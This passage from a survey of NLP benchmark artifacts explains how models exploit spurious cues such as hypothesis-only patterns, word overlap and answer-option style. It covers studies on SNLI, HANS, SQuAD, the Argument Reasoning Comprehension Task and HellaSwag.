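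RoBERTa, a newer model first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, scored 98.9% on the easy examples in this split and 75.8% on the hard ones. It scored 82.7% on the Hard set of Gururangan and colleagues, ten points above DIIN. Better models had narrowed the gap but not closed it.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the cues in the training data were responsible. They trained an older model, InferSent, once on the 44% of SNLI's training examples that contained none of the stronger patterns and once on a random sample of equal size. The model trained without the patterns scored 61.5% on hard examples, compared with 56.0% for the other, and 86.4% on easy ones, compared with 96.9%. This is good evidence that the model had been using the cues. Deleting examples is less promising as a remedy, since it also lowered overall accuracy by about two points and can create new cues.

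### What a low score leaves open

A low partial-input score does not prove that a dataset is good, though some dataset builders treated it as proof. Feng and colleagues showed this in principle with code-word datasets they constructed, and they also found a case in SNLI. When they gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise as well, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong.

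In one of these examples, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", and adding the word "camera" changed the model's answer to contradiction, which was correct. Several of the most similar training examples paired a premise about a child smiling at a camera with a hypothesis about the child crying. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because a person would find the single word useless. But people tend to smile for cameras, so the word is arguably weak but real evidence about the scene. In either case, the model could improve without reading the premise as a sentence, and an ordinary hypothesis-only test would not detect this.

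### What a high score leaves open

A model with access to both sentences may still use the premise even when it could answer from the hypothesis alone. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this on 300 SNLI examples that a simple model or a hypothesis-only model had answered correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. In one example, the original premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis says she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label changes from contradiction to entailment.

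A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data got about 73% of the rewritten examples right. A classifier that saw both sentences but used only their words and short phrases got 16%, so superficial changes in vocabulary don't explain RoBERTa's score. RoBERTa did best when a contradiction became an entailment (90%) and worst when a neutral example became an entailment (42%), where it usually failed to adjust to the new premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that models might ignore the premise, but not proof that they do. Researchers now commonly read the test this way, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* applies the same distinction to records of AI agents' work.

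Elazar and colleagues' random-replacement test gave a less reassuring result. They took MultiNLI examples that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with a random one, which should have changed the answer to neutral. Twelve trained models changed their answers between 47% and 82% of the time. On RTE, an older inference dataset with weaker hypothesis-only cues, the models tested changed their answers at least 97% of the time.

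These results don't contradict those of Srikanth and Rudinger, because both the data and the edits differ. Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI because two randomly paired captions often describe the same sort of person doing incompatible things, and neutral was the right answer in only 70% of the cases they checked. MultiNLI models may also have done poorly because every hypothesis in their training data had been written for its premise, so they had never seen unrelated pairs. When Elazar and colleagues added such pairs to the training data of one model, T5-large, it changed its answer 99.7% of the time, up from 71.5%. Its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 89.3%, so the benchmark score didn't reflect the change.

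A model can pass even this test by only looking for shared words, because a random premise has few in common with the hypothesis. The challenge set HANS targets this reliance on word overlap.

Large language models can also label a hypothesis as entailed for reasons unrelated to the benchmark's training data. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports that models answered "entailment" more often for hypotheses they classified as supported by their own training text, even when the researchers replaced the premise with a random one.

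### When language models write the examples

Language models can now write such datasets far more cheaply than workers can. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral a third of SNLI's training premises and nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers received. Individual examples were often good, and the researchers agreed with 94.3% of the labels in a sample from GPT-4, compared with 92.7% for SNLI.

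The researchers then trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the hypotheses alone. The full results appear in an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024).

| Trained on hypotheses from | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
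| Llama-2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The hypotheses each model wrote were easier to label without the premise than those human workers wrote. Even a classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%). GPT-4's hypotheses evidently contained many of the same patterns as the workers', and more consistently.

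It was also very repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 training contradictions. A classifier that could use only ten words scored above 60% on each of the model-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. Thousands of people wrote SNLI, and their instructions discouraged them from reusing sentences, whereas each language model answered every prompt with no record of what it had written before. This may partly explain the difference.

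Several of the words that gave away the label came from the example about the dogs. "There" indicated entailment in GPT-4's data, "catch" indicated neutral in Llama-2's, and "sitting" and "couch" indicated contradiction in Mistral's. This makes the earlier suspicion about human workers more plausible, although language models are known to copy from their prompts. The models' hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premises, and a manual review of thousands of examples found different content, which suggests that the models had not memorised SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak did not test whether models trained on this data would ignore the premise.

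More careful instructions may help. For *SEA-NLI*, a benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write examples under rules meant to prevent the known cues. The rules banned contradictions made by just adding "not", words like "might" in neutral hypotheses, and differences of more than four words between hypotheses for the same premise. The researchers also removed examples that two simpler models could solve, and native speakers reviewed the rest.

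Chomphooyod and colleagues prompted two language models to label the hypotheses without the premises. The models scored between 21 and 29 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while random guessing would score about 33. The researchers take this as evidence that the dataset resists simple artifacts, but they did not train the models on the hypotheses, and a model that has never seen the labels cannot learn which words go with them. A model may also reasonably answer "neutral" when there is no premise, and answering "neutral" every time would score about 17 on a balanced set.

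A rule that labeled the longest hypotheses entailments and the shortest ones neutral did better, scoring 39 on the normal part of the benchmark and 54 on the hard part. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the higher score to a surplus of entailments in the hard part. The four-word limit had not eliminated the length cue, which was the reverse of SNLI's, where entailments were short and neutral hypotheses long.

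## Word overlap taken for meaning in reading and inference tests

Partial-input tests cannot detect cues that depend on both texts. Word overlap is the best-documented of these cues. A sentence that repeats the words of a question often contains the answer, and a premise that contains every word of a hypothesis often entails it. A model can therefore score well by matching words while ignoring how they fit together. Researchers exposed this shortcut with challenge sets that pair texts with matching words but different meanings.

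### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests reading comprehension with 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph. The usual score, F1, measures how closely the words of a model's answer match those of the correct one.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added to the end of each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph identified him as John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

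A program drafted these sentences by first replacing nouns and adjectives in the question with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign television. The program then took a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park", from a prepared list. It used about 50 grammatical rules to turn the altered question and fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowd workers corrected each draft, and three others rejected any version that was ungrammatical or contradicted the real answer.

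Jia and Liang ran two versions of the test on 1,000 questions. In AddOneSent, they added one of the approved sentences at random. In AddSent, they tried every approved sentence, up to five per question, and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

| F1 score | Original paragraph | Random sentence added | Worst sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

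The last column overstates how much the sentences misled people, because people occasionally make mistakes on any question and here had several chances to make one. With a random sentence, people's scores fell by about 3 points and the models' by about 29.

The wrong answers also suggest that the added sentences caused the errors. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely went from a right answer to a wrong one, they took the new answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. Short questions misled the models less often, probably because changing one word of a short question leaves the added sentence with few words in common with it. The models could also be misled without deliberately borrowing words from the question. Meaningless strings of ten common words, chosen by a search to mislead each model, lowered the four models' average score to 46.1.

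Training on such examples helped much less once the distracting sentences changed. One model's AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after Jia and Liang retrained it with uncorrected drafts of these sentences. When they moved the distracting sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject fake answers it had seen in training, such as Jeff Dean.

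SQuAD did much better on a partial-input test. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on several reading datasets after making either the questions or the passages uninformative. They paired passages with random questions, or replaced each passage with random words that still included possible answers.

| Dataset and task | Complete input | Question only | Passage only |
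|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verb | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, missing noun | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Who-did-What, missing name in a news story | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN, missing name in a news summary | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The model was slightly better at filling in missing verbs in children's stories when it didn't see the story. Models that saw only the passage scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks, which use very simple computer-generated stories. Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD was unusually well designed. Its low question-only score is partly unavoidable, since a model can hardly pick out the right words from a passage of gibberish. More importantly, a model needs both the question and the passage to match words between them, so SQuAD's low scores when one is missing are compatible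 with the failures that Jia and Liang had found a year earlier.

### Three shortcuts in natural language inference

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for the same weakness in natural language inference by building HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set that tests for three shortcuts.

| Shortcut | The model assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
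|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The subsequence rule is a special case of the overlap rule, and the constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule.

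McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these rules because the rules usually work on MultiNLI. They found 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs it covers. The counts were 1,274 to 72 for the subsequence rule and 1,004 to 58 for the constituent rule. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could handle those by learning one more rule about negation instead of dropping the overlap rule. The pairs covered by the three rules make up only 0.6% of MultiNLI's training data, so an in-distribution test would hardly reflect how a model handles them.

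For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for nouns, verbs and other words. The shortcut gives the right answer for five of the templates and the wrong answer for the other five. One template produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran". They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 10,000 per shortcut and 30,000 in all.

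They also controlled for two other reasons a model might succeed or fail. They chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs they appeared with. This excluded pairs such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", which a model could reject just because the second sentence is absurd. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each construction that HANS requires. A model that had only seen "believed" followed by a noun, for example, could not fairly be expected to understand "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer".

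HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the distinction between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. All four were nearly perfect on the examples where the shortcuts work. The last three columns below give their accuracy where the shortcuts fail, averaged over the five templates for each shortcut.

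| Model | How it reads a sentence | MultiNLI | Overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | Ignores word order | 72.4% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| ESIM | Word by word in sequence | 77.3% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | Phrase by phrase, from a supplied grammatical analysis | 67.0% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| BERT | All words at once, after pretraining on ordinary text | 84.1% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

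The models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing because they answered "entailment" almost every time, as a model relying on the shortcuts would. BERT, the best model on MultiNLI, scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

HANS is also fairly hard for people. Three linguists got 97% right, but crowd workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. Some sentences are known to mislead human readers. But the workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so their errors did not fit the pattern the shortcuts would produce.

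### Training data, model design and chance

McCoy and colleagues thought the training data was largely responsible for these failures. Other research had shown that BERT could match verbs to their subjects, so it probably could tell a subject from an object. But the choice of model seemed to matter too, because SPINN did better than DAM and ESIM on two of the shortcuts after training on the same data.

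To test the role of the training data, the models were retrained on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new HANS-style examples. They then did very well on HANS, except that DAM still failed where the answer depended on word order. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed, at 84.4%.

To test whether the models had only memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the added data. In one such run, BERT correctly rejected every subject-object swap without having trained on that template. But it also rejected 97% of valid inferences such as the one from "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" to "The banker ran", wrongly treating word overlap as evidence against them.

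In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), Min, McCoy and colleagues tested two explanations for BERT's failures. One was that BERT lacked the necessary grammatical knowledge and would need many examples of each construction. The other was that BERT had the knowledge but had not learned to use it for inference, so a few examples of one construction should help with others.

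Min et al. (2020) swapped the subjects and objects of MultiNLI sentences to make pairs such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Adding 1,215 of these pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%. BERT also improved on constructions that the new pairs were not designed to teach, such as sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject, where accuracy rose from 41% to 89%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels had no such benefit.

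These results favour the second explanation for most of the overlap cases, but not for passive sentences. BERT scored only 13% on passives where the overlap rule fails, and adding passive examples helped even less than adding swaps. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may lack some of the knowledge it needs for passives.

Chance also strongly affects these scores. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of its final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but on subject-object swaps they ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. The original score of 0% was at the low end of BERT's range, although the average is still far below what guessing would score. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 9.5%, plus or minus 9.8 points, for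 ordinarily trained BERT on the examples where the overlap rule fails.

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can produce many different solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarises later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. The runs that relied on word overlap and the runs that used grammar ended up in separate low-loss regions of weight space. MultiNLI's training data allows both kinds of solution, and small random differences can determine which one a model learns.

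### What failure on a challenge set can establish

HANS is better at detecting shortcuts than a set of merely difficult examples, because each shortcut it tests predicts a specific wrong answer. But a low score alone doesn't show whether a model can't learn the skill or its training just never required it.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out why a model fails a challenge set. They train the model further on a small number of challenge examples, then test it on new examples from both the challenge set and the original dataset. If the model now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model itself probably has a weakness. If the original score falls, the two datasets may conflict, for instance because one contains cues the other does not.

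Liu and colleagues tested models on altered MultiNLI examples, then trained them further on examples altered in the same way. One alteration added "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which reduces word overlap without changing the correct label. ESIM recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy after training on 100 such examples, so the difficulty had come mainly from gaps in its training data. Examples with spelling errors remained hard even after further training, which suggests a weakness in the model.

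A third group of examples was meant to test reasoning about numbers. After training on 100 of them, ESIM was as accurate on this group as it had originally been on MultiNLI, but it got worse on MultiNLI itself. It had probably not learned arithmetic, since three simple rules were enough to score over 80%. About 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled neutral. Challenge sets can contain cues of their own, especially if they are generated automatically. Jia and Liang's SQuAD examples had the same problem, because the distracting sentence always came last.

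### Large language models on the same tests

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested language models that had not been specially trained on MultiNLI, using 3,000 HANS examples for each shortcut. On examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, GPT-4 scored 100% for overlap, 74% for subsequences and 80% for constituents. LLaMA2-Chat-13B scored 42%, 6% and 1%.

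LLaMA2-Chat-70B's scores on HANS depended heavily on the prompt. It scored 41% on the half where the overlap rule fails and 67% on the half where the rule works. With three MultiNLI examples in the prompt, the scores became 4% and 100%, because the model answered "entailment" almost every time. When Yuan and colleagues instead asked it to reason step by step, it scored 70% and 74%. Reporting both halves is important because a model can also do well on one by favoring "non-entailment". Mistral-7B scored 96% where the overlap rule fails but only 54% where the rule works.

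Newer models do better on HANS but have not fully solved it. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports overall scores of 76% for Qwen3-235B, 74% for Gemma3-27B and 66% for Llama3.1-8B, without examples or extended reasoning. Training on MultiNLI can still produce the old pattern. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models trained on a small part of MultiNLI scored 39% and 45% on HANS's non-entailment examples, rising to 48% and 50% with the paper's remedy.

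Evidence about how these models use grammar is mixed. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), Denning, Guo and colleagues compared four models' internal representations of different sentences. Overall, the representations reflected grammatical form more than who was acting on whom, but some components reliably tracked the roles. Information about roles influenced the overall representations less than it influences people's judgments of similarity. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on 9,720 questions about sentences with nested clauses, and compared plausible sentences with implausible ones of the same structure. Models often chose the more plausible reading over the one that the grammar required. Reasoning models did better but made some of the same errors. However, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) points out that some earlier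 failures on nested sentences came from tests without examples in the prompt, and that eight examples improved the results significantly. It also cites Oh and Linzen's argument that current models generally surpass people on most linguistic tasks.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed every noun from MultiNLI sentence pairs and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained. The seven large language models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 70% of it. On ANLI, whose writers had to find hypotheses that fooled strong models, they kept between 14% and 29%. The difference between the datasets was much smaller for Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, but it was tested on only 400 items from each.

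The models might have recognised damaged MultiNLI items from their training data. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on items in MultiNLI's style than on items written to avoid its known cues. With function words such as "not" removed instead, the advantage reversed. Familiar cues can therefore help a model answer even when it can't have memorised the item. But the experiment doesn't show that models depend on those cues when they have the whole sentence.

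Sun and colleagues tested whole sentences that combined several cues. In their hardest set, five cues all suggest entailment:

- The hypothesis is shorter than the premise.
- It shares most of its words with the premise.
- It has a similar meaning to the premise.
- One of the sentences contains a word such as "might".
- The hypothesis says "he" about someone in a mostly male occupation.

The set has 6,000 examples, divided equally among the three labels. In a second set, each example has three of the five cues, chosen at random.

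| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Guessing would score 33%. Sun and colleagues conclude that simple cues still mislead strong models when enough cues point the same way, and that extended reasoning helps only slightly. A clear exception is GPT-5.1 when tested with three cues, where extended reasoning raised its score from 71% to 88%.

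Some of the labels are questionable, however. A neutral example might pair a premise about a plumber called Morgan who builds furniture with the hypothesis "He might build furniture". Sun and colleagues call this neutral because the premise does not give Morgan's gender. Many readers would assume that "he" refers to Morgan and answer "entailment". The main results include no human scores for comparison. A model that read every neutral example this way could score at most 67%. Since the five-cue set always includes the gender cue, these labels may cause part of the drop from three cues to five. They can't explain all the errors, because the models also did worse on contradictions than on entailments.

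## Multiple-choice text tests answered from the options alone

People who build multiple-choice tests usually have to create the wrong answers specially. If the wrong answers are then worded differently from the right ones, a model can pick out the right answer without the question, much as hypothesis-only classifiers predicted labels in SNLI. Since 2017, researchers have found this weakness in tests of story understanding, argument, common sense and general knowledge, including several whose builders had tried to prevent it.

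### Two endings for one story

In the Story Cloze task, a system reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him more. In the right ending, the girl finds this charming and gives him a second chance. The wrong ending is "John was happy about being rejected."

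The same crowd worker wrote both endings for a story, so differences between writers could not reveal the answer. Each ending had to make sense on its own, and other workers rated the finished stories. The task's creators tried nine simple methods, which all scored about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The first published system to pass 60% appeared about a year later.

In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier that chose the right one of two story endings 72.4% of the time without access to the story. It learned from 3,366 endings, using only each ending's length, its four-character sequences, and its short word sequences with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their part of speech. When the classifier judged endings one at a time, it was right 64.5% of the time. Accuracy was higher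 on pairs because the researchers could compare the two endings and, if both got the same label, reverse the one with lower confidence.

The differences in style were small. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Wrong endings had fewer pronouns, fewer exclamation marks and more negative words such as "hates". Earlier studies had found that deceptive writing also tends to be shorter and to contain fewer pronouns. Having one person write both endings had removed the differences between writers, but Schwartz and colleagues concluded that people write differently when asked for an ending that doesn't fit.

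They also tested a language model that used the story. It compared how probable each ending was after the story with how probable the ending was by itself, and it chose the right ending 67.7% of the time, less often than the classifier that used only the endings. Combining the two methods gave 75.2%, then the best published result, which a researcher who looked only at the leaderboard would have taken as progress in understanding stories.

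### Arguments and the word "not"

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task presents a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The wrong warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google, which would support the opposite claim.

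BERT scored 77% on this task in the best of 20 runs, only three points below people without training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious because BERT had only 1,210 training examples and the items seem to require outside knowledge, such as how monopolies relate to consumer choice. In the items that were easy for BERT, they noticed that it was using particular words in the warrants, especially "not".

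They described the usefulness of a cue with three quantities:

- Applicability (α) is the number of items in which the cue occurs in exactly one of the two warrants.
- Productivity (π) is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the cue is correct.
- Coverage (ξ) is the applicability divided by the total number of items.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, "not" is in exactly one option in 640 of them, and it marks the right option in 390. The applicability is 640, the productivity is 390/640, or about 0.61, and the coverage is 0.64. A rule that picks the option with "not" and guesses on the other 360 items would get 390 + 180 = 570 right, or 57%. In general, for a test with two options:

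score = ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2

These proportions match those Niven and Kao found for "not" in the whole dataset. The cue was stronger in the training data, with a productivity of 0.65 and a coverage of 0.66, than in the test data (0.52 and 0.77). By the formula above, the rule would score about 60% on the training items but only 52% on the test items, so "not" alone can't explain a score of 77%. BERT also relied less on "not" than simpler models did. Niven and Kao found many other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "will not".

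Niven and Kao then ran a partial-input test. BERT's best run scored 71% on the warrants alone, 75% on the warrants and reason, and 73% on the warrants and claim. They added the gains of four and two points to the 71% and concluded that cues accounted for the whole 77%. This sum is not very convincing, because it combines the best runs of different models. In the median run, BERT scored lower with the reason or the claim added than with the warrants alone.

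The mirrored test set is much better evidence. It adds a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, which works because the wrong warrant in each item supports the opposite claim. For example, if the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is correct in one item and wrong in its copy, so a model that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant both times and score exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, scored 53% in its best run and 50.5% in its median run.

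Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The result itself shows only that BERT's choice hardly depended on whether the claim was negated, but a model that misses the negation doesn't know which conclusion the warrant is supposed to support. The mirrored items also contained cues. Models whose training included such items beat chance, which Niven and Kao attribute to combinations of words across the claim and the warrant.

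*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reports that adding mirrored items to the training data left its models doing no better than guessing. The task's builders took this as a sign that the task couldn't be solved just by looking at the words. Niven and Kao's results suggest instead that the mirrored items had cancelled out the cues in the training data, leaving those models little else to learn from.

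### Filtering machine-written endings in SWAG

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, tried to keep such cues out of a dataset while building it. SWAG has 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". Most right endings came from the video's real next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The researchers selected the wrong endings by adversarial filtering, in which classifiers look for options that are easy to recognise as wrong so that the builders can replace them. It worked as follows:

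1. The language model wrote 1,023 different endings for each question, and nine of these served as the provisional wrong endings.
2. The researchers put a random 80% of the questions into a training set and trained classifiers on it to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. The classifiers scored the endings of the other 20%. For each question, the researchers took out two wrong endings that scored lower than the real one, and replaced them with endings from the pool that scored higher than the ones removed.
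4. They repeated the second and third steps with new random splits until the classifiers' accuracy had fallen from about 60% to nearly 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.
5. Crowd workers then read the real ending alongside five of the remaining wrong ones. The researchers dropped any wrong ending that a worker called gibberish or preferred to all the others.

The classifiers used only features of an ending's style, such as its length, its word choice, the order of its common words, and how predictable it was to a language model. Zellers and colleagues chose not to filter out absurd events, such as someone riding a horse using a hose, because these are wrong for reasons other than style.

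The method removed the simplest cues. FastText, which had labelled 67% of SNLI's hypotheses correctly, scored only 29% on SWAG when given just the endings. However, a stronger classifier given the same input scored about 43%, and Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained. With the complete questions, the best model scored 59% and people scored 88%.

BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG. To find out how, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) trained and tested it on altered versions of the questions. BERT scored 74.8% from the endings alone. Shuffling the words within each ending while keeping the context lowered its score by less than 10 points. With no context and shuffled endings, it still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on intact questions.

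To find out why the filtering had failed, Zellers and colleagues repeated it with BERT as the classifier. On endings from the original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell much below 75%, however many replacements they made. On endings from GPT, a newer language model, it fell below 30%. Filtering can only choose among the endings a language model generates, and most of the older model's endings evidently contained signs of machine authorship that BERT could detect and the earlier classifiers could not.

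### HellaSwag and its validity

For HellaSwag, the researchers started again, using GPT to write the wrong answers and the larger version of BERT to filter them. Its 70,000 questions are based on video captions and how-to articles from WikiHow.

Filtering lowered BERT's accuracy more when the endings were short. On WikiHow, accuracy fell to 35% with one-sentence endings, about 40% with two sentences and about 50% with three, because GPT had more chances to make a detectable mistake in a longer ending. Short endings could also be hard for people. Before any human checking, people chose the real ending for only 60% of the video captions, whose endings averaged 13 tokens, compared with 93.5% for two-sentence WikiHow endings. Zellers and colleagues used two sentences for WikiHow. For the captions, they raised the human score to 94% by repeatedly replacing wrong endings that workers found realistic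 and keeping the clearest questions.

On the finished HellaSwag test set, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. BERT scored low partly because the researchers had kept endings that it misclassified. But the other models they tested scored even lower, so the endings were hard for them too. BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, which suggests that most of what it had learned from SWAG was specific to that dataset.

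Zellers and colleagues estimated from the models of the day that reaching human performance would take a billion hours on a single graphics card, unless algorithms improved. They also said that future models might succeed merely by finding new spurious patterns. By 2025, Qwen-2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 92% on their benchmark.

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, argue that such scores don't show common sense. They used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to check all 10,042 questions in the validation set, which most developers use as the test. Claude labelled the right ending nonsensical in 1.5% of questions, and at least one wrong ending nonsensical in 84.5%. It found grammatical errors in the right ending in 6.1% of questions, and in at least one wrong ending in 39.4%. The figures for wrong endings are higher partly because each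 question has three of them, and some may have been labelled nonsensical only because they didn't fit the context, as the test intends. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a model could often find the right answer by choosing the best-written ending. Claude rated another ending just as good as the official answer in 21.1% of questions.

Chizhov and colleagues removed the context or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text. On average, ten models gave the same answer with and without the context on 68% of the questions. For about 18% of the questions, all ten models chose the right answer without the context.

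The 68% figure is less informative than it seems, because two high scores on the same questions have to overlap. Qwen-2.5 scored 92% with the real context and 70% with placeholder text, so it must have answered at least 62% of the questions correctly both times. The 70% score is more informative because it shows that the endings alone took the model about two thirds of the way from guessing to its score with the real context, although it needed the context for about a quarter of the questions. Memorization probably doesn't explain the result, because the models also repeated many of their wrong answers, but Chizhov and colleagues can't rule it out for models whose training data is secret.

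GoldenSwag is a filtered set of 1,525 HellaSwag questions on which models do worse without the context. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right ending from the options alone. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. The filtering had apparently removed questions that a model could answer from the options without this training, but left differences between right and wrong endings that a model can learn from examples. It may have made those differences more consistent by removing questions whose right endings were badly written.

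Chizhov and colleagues found the same problem in PIQA as in HellaSwag. PIQA tests common sense about everyday physical tasks, with two options per question. The model Gemma 3 scored 86% with the questions and 77% without them. On WinoGrande, whose builders used a different filtering method called AFLite, Gemma 3 scored 50% without the questions, as expected from guessing. Instead of removing HellaSwag's questions, Li, Li and colleagues, in *HellaSwag-Pro*, rewrote them in seven ways to check whether models understand a situation or have only memorised familiar wording.

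### Guessing the missing question

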